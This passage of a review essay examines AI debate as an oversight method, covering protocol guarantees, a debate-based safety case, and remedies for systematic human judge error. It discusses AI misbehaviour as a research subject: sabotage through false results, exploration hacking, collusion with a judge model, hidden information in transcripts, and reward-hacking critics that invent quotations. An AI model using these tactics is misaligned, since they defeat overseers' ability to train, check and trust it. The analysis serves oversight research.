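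If Alice's answer is false, Bob has at least a 1/ρ chance in each round of picking another false answer. Over d rounds, the chance that the debate ends at a false answer is at least 1/ρᵈ. With ρ = 4 and five rounds, that is 1 in 1,024, so the protocol repeats the debate many times. In this example, about 3,070 repetitions, each with one human judgement, would catch a lie 95% of the time. If every claim had 99 subclaims, checking all the subclaims at the fifth level would take about 9.5 billion judgements.

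Li and colleagues call honesty a dominant strategy in their protocol, meaning it is each side's best choice whatever the other does. An honest Alice with a sufficiently stable argument always wins. Bob only has to follow the rule for picking subclaims and doesn't need to know where a mistake is. The guarantee holds for each question separately, whereas the one for prover-estimator debate holds only on average.

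They also prove a lower limit on how often such protocols must consult human judgement. If no argument for the answer has a smaller ρ at any step, and all the final points are different, a protocol needs at least 0.9 × ρᵈ consultations to be right 95% of the time. In the example that is about 920, including any that Bob makes himself. The limit applies to every protocol that can only consult people's judgement and has no information about how they reach it.

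These numbers also show how accurate the judges must be. In the theorem, an honest Alice wins every debate only because the judge never makes a mistake. If people misjudged one final point in every hundred, she would lose about 31 of the 3,070 debates. A dishonest Alice might lose only about three more, a difference that would be hard to detect.

People must also be right about how the subclaims support the conclusion. The protocol tests whether the conclusion would still hold if there were errors in the subclaims, but it does not test the rule for combining them. It therefore does not solve the problem of overlapping evidence that Bowkis and colleagues raised.

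### What else a safety case needs

Even with good judges and a protocol that defeats obfuscated arguments, a developer who wanted to argue that an AI system is safe would have to show that training worked and that the system stays honest in use. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) sets out what such an argument would need. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe for a particular use.

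The researchers, all affiliated with UK AISI, imagine a company that trains an AI agent by prover-estimator debate and has it do AI research. They consider the danger that the agent sabotages the research, for example by reporting false results. The agent works in an offline data centre for perhaps 12 hours at a time, doing what would take a person one or two weeks, and returns something like a research paper. The company then resets the data centre.

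Their case rests on four claims, and each could be false even if the judges were perfect.

| Claim | How it could fail with perfect judges |
|---|---|
| Training has brought the agent close to an equilibrium of the debate game | The agent never tries some of the winning arguments |
| At such an equilibrium, the agent is wrong in at most a small share of cases | Obfuscated arguments win, or small errors in subclaims change the conclusion |
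| The share of wrong answers stays small while the company uses the agent | The agent meets new kinds of task, or behaves well only during training |
| The company can tolerate that share of wrong answers | A few wrong answers are enough to do serious harm |

The claim about equilibrium assumes good human input. Buhl and colleagues expect random mistakes to average out over training, so they worry about systematic ones. They split the assumption into two parts. People's verdicts must be close enough to the truth, and the model that imitates those verdicts must match them closely enough. Trial debates on questions with known answers could support the first part, though the results might not carry over to other questions, and nobody knows how much systematic error is acceptable. The second part could fail if the model deliberately misrepresented people's judgement, perhaps in collusion with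 the agent. The researchers expect good human input to be among the hardest parts of the case to establish.

The guarantee also needs the structure of the debate to lead to the truth. For example, Alice might use a word to mean one thing in one subclaim and something else elsewhere. A person who sees only the last subclaim would judge it correctly and miss the change of meaning. Cross-examination guards against this, but prover-estimator debate doesn't include it.

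Even if honesty wins at equilibrium, training might not reach that equilibrium. Buhl and colleagues are most concerned about exploration hacking, in which a system avoids trying certain strategies so that training won't reinforce them. For example, a debater might keep a strong counterargument hidden from people by never using it, and the judge would then have no chance to reward it.

Buhl and colleagues don't know how to rule this out, and they call it a major gap. One of their ideas is to keep training one debater against a fixed opponent and see whether the trained debater finds ways to win that it had been missing. They also note that more exploration doesn't necessarily lead to better results if the reward is bad. If judges prefer some kinds of lie, a system that explores more thoroughly is more likely to find those lies.

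To keep the agent honest in use, the company would continue to hold debates on every answer and action, and the agent would keep learning from the results. In the original proposal, by contrast, the debates can stop after training. The agent's final paper would have to pass several separate debates before anyone relied on it.

The claim about tolerable errors depends on the offline data centre and the regular resets, which limit the harm the agent can do. Because nobody can tell which errors the judges will miss, the researchers assume that each one does the most harm possible. They consider this plausible for the use they describe, but the argument fails where even a few wrong answers could be catastrophic. They conclude that nobody can yet make a strong case of this kind.

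### What honest debaters can leave out

Buhl and colleagues also admit that debates about whether a paper is true may miss claims that are true but subtly misleading. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) examines a general form of this problem. A debater usually has many ways to win while saying only true things, and can choose the one that also serves some other purpose.

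Their example is a debate about whether a bridge is unsafe. Alice can prove that it is unsafe while choosing evidence that suggests neglected maintenance caused the damage. Suppose both ends have cracked welds, and a different contractor maintained each end. If Alice mentions only the welds at the north end, everything she says is true and the verdict is correct, but the judge may leave the debate blaming the northern contractor. Bob is arguing that the bridge is safe, so he has no reason to mention the cracks at the south end.

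Holland and colleagues prove a mathematical version of this for the doubly-efficient protocol that allows for disagreement among people. Alice's predictions of how people would answer need only be accurate to within a small margin, so she can shift each one slightly up if some hidden fact is true and slightly down if it is false. In the least sensitive tasks the theorem covers, a shift of just under 0.04 percentage points barely affects her chance of winning. But the shifts add up over a long debate, until the transcript contains substantial information about the hidden fact.

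The shift at each step is very small. The amount revealed grows at least in proportion to the number of steps times the square of the shift, so with a shift this small it may take millions of steps to reveal much. The theorem is also about what somebody could in principle work out from the transcript, not what a reader would notice or believe. It proves that a correct verdict doesn't prevent hidden communication, but it isn't evidence that debaters can mislead people this way.

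As a partial remedy, Holland and colleagues let Bob object when Alice's predictions have been off in the same direction over many steps. By their theorem, checking 256 steps together is enough to catch a shift of about 0.04 percentage points. To catch a shift half that size, the judge has to check four times as many steps. The remedy wouldn't stop Alice from mentioning only the northern welds, because each of her statements about them is accurate.

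## Can debate be designed to tolerate human error?

The theorems about debate assume that people correctly answer the small question left at the end of a debate. A more tolerant design would let the honest debater win even when some of those answers are wrong. In *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, Irving (2025) works out what such a design has to assume about people. Developers could also add judges, discard doubtful verdicts, choose judges more carefully or limit what debaters may say. All of these remedies rely somewhat less on the person and more on the rules, but they still depend on facts about people that somebody has to measure.

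### An ideal computation too large to run

Irving separates two parts of a debate theorem. One is an ideal computation, M, that would give a safe answer if run in full. The other is the debate, which reproduces M's answer while skipping nearly all of its steps.

M is usually a tree. The main question splits into smaller questions, those split again, and people answer the smallest ones, at the leaves. Li and colleagues note that if every question splits into q smaller ones and the tree has d levels, visiting every leaf takes qᵈ human answers. If q is ten and d is six, that is a million answers.

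Irving writes human judgement as a function H: X → ΔY. It takes a question from the set X and returns a probability for each answer in the set Y, because people don't always give the same answer. M(H) is the ideal computation with people supplying the answers at the leaves. The theorems then need one assumption about people, that M(H) is safe.

A debate that reproduces M(H) perfectly also reproduces its mistakes, so M has to be designed to tolerate human error. M can reduce random error by querying enough people. Systematic error is harder, because M has to use different questions that avoid the mistake. For example, if most people wrongly distrust a statistical method, M could include a step in which they try it on data whose true pattern they already know.

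Irving thinks this is a strong requirement on M. He suggests starting from a weaker computation, N, which would be safe if people made no mistakes, or perhaps only random ones, but is unsafe with real people. Researchers would then look for a modest assumption, G, about human error and a protocol that is safe whenever G is true. They could design a new kind of debate, or turn N into a more robust M and use the existing kind of debate on M.

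Irving's candidate for G is that H is wrong on at most a fraction ε of questions drawn from a distribution μ, which describes how often each question comes up. This limits how often people are wrong, but not on which questions. Irving hopes that researchers can use other means to handle the mistakes they already know about.

### Letting Bob overrule people

In Irving's protocol, Alice argues that a statement is true and Bob tries to show that it is false. Bob also gets a limited power to overrule people.

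1. Bob chooses a rule R that marks certain questions for rejection.
2. Whenever the debate puts a marked question to a person, Bob may replace the person's answer with any answer he likes.
3. R may mark at most a fraction ε of questions, measured by μ.

Bob is allowed to overwrite some of people's answers, even though he may be lying. If G is true, all of people's mistakes fit within his allowance. When Alice supports a false statement with an argument that exploits a common mistake, Bob can mark the questions people get wrong and fill in the right answers. He then wins as he would in front of a judge who made no mistakes. The people running the debate don't need to know which answers were wrong.

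The drawback is that Alice may lose even when defending a true statement, because Bob can replace correct answers too. Irving shows that, if both debaters have unlimited computing power, Alice can win if and only if she has an argument that is robust to an ε-fraction of errors. As in prover-estimator debate, an argument from a majority is safer than a proof that fails if any step is wrong. Suppose Alice claims that most of 1,000 studies show that a drug works, and people's answers support her on 600 of them. If Bob may change ten answers, she still has at least 590 and wins.

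A real Bob would also have to find the mistakes. Irving warns that debaters with limited computing power can use only rejection rules they can describe efficiently. He tentatively expects that some useful guarantee would still hold.

Even stating the rule is hard, since R has to cover every question that could come up. Irving proposes saving a copy of Bob, called Cliff, after the debaters receive the main question. Anyone can ask Cliff whether he would reject a certain question, then reset him so that earlier questions don't influence later answers. Before the debate, the organisers draw sample questions from μ and check that Cliff doesn't reject too many. But Cliff must work out in advance which answers to reject anywhere in the tree. Irving considers building Cliff gradually as the debate moves down the tree, but different branches can contain overlapping questions, and Irving doesn't know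 how to divide the allowance between them.

### Which questions does the error rate cover?

The bound ε has a definite meaning only once somebody chooses μ, the distribution of questions. μ could be a natural distribution, such as the questions people normally receive, or it could be the questions that reach people once trained debaters are playing well. Irving points out that these could be very different, because debaters might concentrate on strange questions that people usually get wrong.

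A hypothetical example shows how much the choice matters. Suppose people are normally asked a million different questions, all equally often, and get 10,000 of them (1%) wrong. Suppose also that one debate can reach 1,000 of these questions, and that people get 300 of those (30%) wrong.

| What Bob may reject | Number of questions | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1% of the questions this debate can reach | 10 | He can't correct all 300 mistakes, so a lie can win |
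| 1% of the questions people normally receive | 10,000 | He can overwrite all 1,000 answers, so even the truth loses |
| 30% of the questions this debate can reach | 300 | He can correct every mistake, but Alice needs a very robust argument |

With the 30% allowance, people's answers would have to support Alice on more than 800 of the 1,000 drug studies.

The error rate that matters is therefore the one on questions that skilled debaters choose. Developers can identify these questions by watching trained systems debate. They would still have to measure how often people get them wrong, and measure again whenever further training changed the questions.

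### How large should the allowance be?

Irving wants assumptions about people that are sensible before any testing and that experiments can verify. In a comment on the post, Wei Dai asked him how anyone could verify ε when many of the questions have no known answers to check people's answers against.

One of Irving's two replies was that a developer can sometimes get more accurate answers by spending more, for example on a team with more expertise and time. If the developer also knows μ, which Irving concedes is hard, they can get some idea of ε by comparing ordinary answers with these better ones. If a careful team disagreed with 40 of 1,000 sampled answers, the developer might estimate an error rate of about 4%. That estimate would leave out any mistakes the careful team made too.

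Irving's other suggestion is to set ε by what the system can still achieve. A developer who wants help with AI safety research would raise ε until the system stopped making progress, then lower it a little. Irving says this option "isn't amazing" but expects developers to set many safety parameters this way. The resulting ε is the amount of human error the system can tolerate while still doing useful work, which may be less than people make. If useful work stops when ε reaches 2% and people are wrong 5% of the time, the guarantee doesn't apply.

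Wei Dai also doubted that many questions have sufficiently robust arguments. In his analogy, Alice and Bob debate whether a particular computer program will eventually stop, and an oracle that can determine this for any program takes the person's place. If μ covers all programs evenly, only a tiny fraction are relevant to this one, so Bob can overwrite every answer that would help Alice. She seems to have little chance unless she can prove the answer herself. Wei Dai wasn't sure how relevant the analogy was, and asked whether Bob chooses his rule after seeing the main question. Irving's reply dealt only with setting ε, but in the version with Cliff, Bob does choose it after seeing the question.

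Another commenter, Roger Dearnaley, argued that researchers need a much richer theory of human error. People make more mistakes when they are tired, rushed or manipulated, and manipulation can push their mistakes in a predictable direction. In a debate, one side may be causing the judge's mistakes, so an error rate measured without skilled debaters could be too low.

### Adding more judges

A panel can correct mistakes that its members make independently. If five judges are each right 60% of the time and don't influence one another, the majority is right 68% of the time. That figure falls to 32% if each judge is right only 40% of the time.

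| Each judge's accuracy | One judge | Majority of 5 | Majority of 101 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% on every question | 60% | 68% | 98% |
| 40% on every question | 40% | 32% | 2% |
| 60%, with everyone always agreeing | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| 90% on half the questions, 30% on the rest | 60% | 58% | 50% |

Adding more judges changes nothing when they all share the same error. In the last row, the judges are right 60% of the time on average and vote independently on each question, but a panel of five does slightly worse than one judge. This is because voting makes the panel almost always right on the easy questions and almost always wrong on the hard ones. To know whether a panel will help, a researcher therefore has to measure how often most judges are wrong about the same question.

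According to *When Consensus Acquits*, the standard theory of collective verdicts since Condorcet assumes that judges receive independent evidence, so each extra vote to convict makes guilt more likely. The paper examines how this assumption can fail in courts that someone may have captured. Debate raises a similar worry, because all the judges on a panel may read the same transcript, in which a trained debater has written its arguments to win as many of their votes as possible.

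*Judge hacking in recursive debate protocols* (Voudouris, Witte and Akata, 2026) discusses this danger. According to Carro and colleagues, it argues that systematic errors by judges could let dishonest debaters win, and that diverse juries might reduce the risk. A larger panel wouldn't help if its members shared a bias. The paper also stresses that a jury has to withstand the worst claim a debater can bring, whereas the debaters in Carro and colleagues' experiments argued for statements they had been given.

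Existing results show how hard it is to find judges whose errors are independent. If people's errors in Carro and colleagues' study had been independent, majorities of three would have been right about 66% of the time instead of 62.5%, though the shortfall could be due to chance. *SLMJury* (2026) tested panels of AI models that judged whether answers were correct. The best panel of three was right only slightly more often than the best single judge (89.61% versus 89.55%), because the strongest models made mostly the same mistakes. Choosing models with different weaknesses might work better, but it would require knowing which cases each one gets wrong.

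Letting judges talk to each other can help or hurt, depending on who is on the panel. Carro and colleagues found that when seven copies of one AI model discussed a debate, their accuracy went from 50.9% to 48.1%, a change that could be due to chance. In panels that mixed different models and personas, accuracy rose from 58.3% to 64.3%. Among the copies, judges who were in the minority before the discussion abandoned a right answer 16.5% of the time and a wrong one 8.6% of the time. In the mixed panels, such judges abandoned a right answer 11.1% of the time and a wrong one 27.8% of the time. The study can't show whether the models or the personas made the difference. Requiring a unanimous verdict did the most harm, cutting the accuracy of three-judge panels of copies from 49.0% to 44.0%.

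A developer using human judges could balance a panel by opinion without knowing which opinion is true. In Carro and colleagues' study, people who began with a true general belief reached the right verdict 70% of the time, compared with 44% for those who began with a false one. At those rates, if votes were independent, a majority of five people who began with the false belief would be right only 39% of the time. A panel split three to two between the groups might raise that to 58% or 68%, depending on which group had the extra seat. But balancing also gives a mistaken minority more votes on questions that most people get right. To find out whether it helps overall, researchers would have to test it both on those questions and on ones that most people get wrong.

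According to *RoPoLL*, which studies panels of AI models, one corrupted judge can also distort the plain average of a panel's scores by any amount, while a more robust way of averaging can tolerate corruption in up to half the panel. A lie that fools more than half would still succeed.

Independence also matters for the evidence inside a debate. Prover-estimator debate can create stable arguments by taking a majority over several pieces of evidence, but this assumes that the pieces are independent, and consulting people at the leaves can't verify that. Brown-Cohen and colleagues acknowledged this problem, and *Correlated evidence can quietly break debate's stability construction*, a forum post by someone who doesn't work on debate, later drew attention to it.

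### Leaving some questions undecided

Confident verdicts were more accurate than doubtful ones in several of the experiments with people, so a developer could train only on the confident ones. But this changes what the debaters learn. In the following invented example, a debater tells each lie in 100 debates against an honest opponent.

| Lie | Verdicts it wins, out of 100 | Confident verdicts for the lie | Confident verdicts for the honest side | Lie's share of confident verdicts |
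|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confusing | 40 | 5 | 30 | 14% |
| Reassuring | 35 | 25 | 20 | 56% |

Both lies lose more often than they win when every verdict counts, but the reassuring lie wins when only confident verdicts count, so training on those verdicts would reward it. Researchers would therefore have to train debaters on the confident verdicts and check whether those verdicts remained accurate, even if they were accurate before training.

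Irving and colleagues suggested in 2018 letting a debater argue that a question is too hard to settle. Suppose a lie wins 60% of the time against the best honest reply, and a successful plea that the question is too hard counts as half a win for each side. If the judge accepts every such plea from the honest debater, the liar averages no more than the 0.50 wins that an honest debater would average against another honest debater. But if the judge accepts only 70% of the pleas and otherwise names the liar the winner, the honest debater averages 0.35 wins by pleading, less than the 0.40 it gets by arguing. The judge has to accept more than 80% of the pleas for pleading to be better than arguing. Even at 90%, the liar averages 0.55, more than it would get by being honest.

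This remedy therefore requires judges who almost always recognise a justified plea of ignorance and still reject evasions. Researchers could test both abilities by having debaters plead ignorance on a mix of questions, some that the available evidence settles and some that it doesn't.

### Choosing and training judges

Selecting the judges with the highest scores can seem to improve accuracy when those judges were only lucky. Suppose 100 people each judge 20 debates and all have the same true accuracy of 60%. The ten with the highest scores will average close to 80%, but on new debates they will average about 60%. To show that selection works, researchers need to retest the chosen judges on new debates, ideally with debaters who have practised against those judges.

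Overall scores also don't show how a judge reaches a verdict. Elasky and colleagues found two weaknesses in debates between AI models: critics no better than the judge, and judges accepting the critic's word without checking the answer. They recommend checking for both before using verdicts for training on a new kind of question. Researchers could test people in the same way by having critics object to correct answers as well as wrong ones, since a judge who merely defers to criticism would then start rejecting correct answers.

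Another option is to train judges on the debates they will face. *Quantilized debate and consultancy in image environments* did this with a machine judge in a simple image task. With a single adviser, a fixed judge became less accurate as the adviser grew more capable, but its accuracy in debates held steady. When the judge was trained too, debate worked about as well as a single adviser, so most of the benefit of having an opponent disappeared.

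Judges could practise on questions with known answers, but they might learn habits that don't work on other questions. UK AISI notes that people can partly judge an expert's trustworthiness from surface features such as tone, confidence and crispness, and asks whether AI models give similar signals. A judge who learned to trust crisp answers would do well only until debaters learned to give crisp false ones. Tests of judge training should therefore use debaters that have had a chance to adapt to the training.

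### Restricting how debaters argue

A developer could also ban tactics that win votes whether or not the debater is right. Liu and colleagues measured the effect of four such tactics in their debates about detective stories: padding, jargon, logical fallacies, and anchoring, which exploits people's tendency to give too much weight to what they hear first. Each of 369 people read one debate, chose which suspect they thought was guilty, and earned a $0.50 bonus if they were right.

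Together, the tactics moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them, with a 95% confidence interval of 2.9 to 14.2. Estimates for individual tactics ranged from 7.1 to 11.1 points, and each could have been due to chance. If an honest debater normally won 55% of verdicts, a shift of 8.6 points would reduce that to about 46%, and training would start to reward lying.

The researchers kept only rewritten debates that changed the verdict of at least one of six AI models and moved none of them the other way, so that figure doesn't estimate the effect of ordinary jargon or padding. They also used only four stories. But nobody had trained the debaters to use these tactics on people, so a trained system might do better.

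Some restrictions are much easier to enforce than others. Software can enforce a word limit, and organisers can vary which side speaks first, but banning fallacies requires somebody to recognise them, which is part of what makes judging hard. A ban on jargon could stop an honest debater from using the precise term that settles the matter.

Debaters may also switch to tactics that the rules still allow. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, a critic trained against a deliberately weakened model judge often ignored the mathematics. It invented quotations, falsely claimed that its opponent had misread the question, and used bold type and capital letters for emphasis. The judge was easily swayed. Software could strip out the formatting and check the quotations, as it did for human judges in Michael and colleagues' experiment, but it could not easily tell whether the opponent had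 misread the question. Letting the criticised side reply seemed to help, though the researchers call that evidence tentative.

Liu and colleagues showed that style can sway people, but they did not test a ban. To test one, researchers would train debaters with and without the ban and compare how often the honest side won. Only removing jargon from existing debates would not show what debaters might learn to use in its place.

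### What researchers now ask of cognitive scientists

Irving and Askell's seven questions about judges have become part of a funded research agenda. UK AISI runs the Alignment Project, whose cognitive science agenda says that the 2019 paper inspired its questions about systematic human error. Several of them concern the remedies above:

- Does training improve if confident verdicts, or judges whose confidence matches their accuracy, count for more?
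- Does it help to pool several people's verdicts, or to let people discuss a case first?
- Is it worth giving judges more time if they then produce fewer verdicts?
- Which questions should people ask an AI system to find out whether its answer is right?
- When weaker AI systems assist a judge, does the judge ignore them or follow them slavishly?

The agenda also calls for human trials of particular protocols. Nobody had yet tested prover-estimator debate in an experiment, and recent experiments had not used cross-examination. Irving's protocol would be as hard as cross-examination to test with human debaters, because nobody can save a copy of the person playing Bob.

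In another requested experiment, researchers would make small changes to the inputs of a debate with human participants and see whether the outcome changes. This would give them some idea of how many arguments are robust enough for Irving's protocol, without their needing to know the right answers. But random changes would be too easy a test, because Bob would choose the most damaging ones.

Researchers at UK AISI and several universities have also repeated the 2019 call in more general terms. In *AI alignment is a human problem*, Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues argue that people's judgements affect every stage of training, but that researchers have barely examined the cognitive and social properties of those judgements. They identify five bottlenecks: bias, conflicting values, limited attention, difficulty imagining what would have happened otherwise, and lack of expertise to check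 an answer. *The cognitive science of AI alignment*, a workshop proposal and self-described "call to arms", raises the question of what human feedback actually measures.

One way to answer that question is to apply signal detection theory, which psychologists use to separate how well people can tell two things apart from how readily they say yes. A proposal for debate experiments would have judges rate the truth of each subclaim, and their confidence in that rating, before they choose a winner. Researchers would then calculate

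d′ = z(true subclaims accepted) − z(false subclaims accepted),

where z converts a proportion into a distance from the middle of a bell curve, in standard deviations. A judge who can't tell true subclaims from false ones has a d′ of zero.

| Judge | True subclaims accepted | False subclaims accepted | d′ | Right overall, if half are true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 84% | 16% | 2.0 | 84% |
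| Trusting | 98% | 52% | 2.0 | 73% |

The trusting judge makes more mistakes but is equally good at telling true subclaims from false ones. Telling this judge to demand more evidence might be enough, whereas a judge with a low d′, who has trouble telling the two apart, would need better evidence or training. A related measure, meta-d′, captures how well a judge's confidence distinguishes correct ratings from mistaken ones. If meta-d′ is less than about half of d′, the proposal treats the judge's confidence as poorly calibrated, so confidence would be a bad basis for deciding which verdicts to discard.

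The proposal also includes a debater trained on data from psychology experiments so that it can exploit people's biases, and another model that warns the judge about manipulative subclaims or blocks them. Nobody knows whether such a model could recognise manipulation in a free-flowing argument, and it might block honest points.

Both d′ and meta-d′ depend on which subclaims the judge sees. A judge with a d′ of 2 on ordinary subclaims could have a negative d′ on the subclaims a trained debater chooses, and would then accept false ones more often than true ones.
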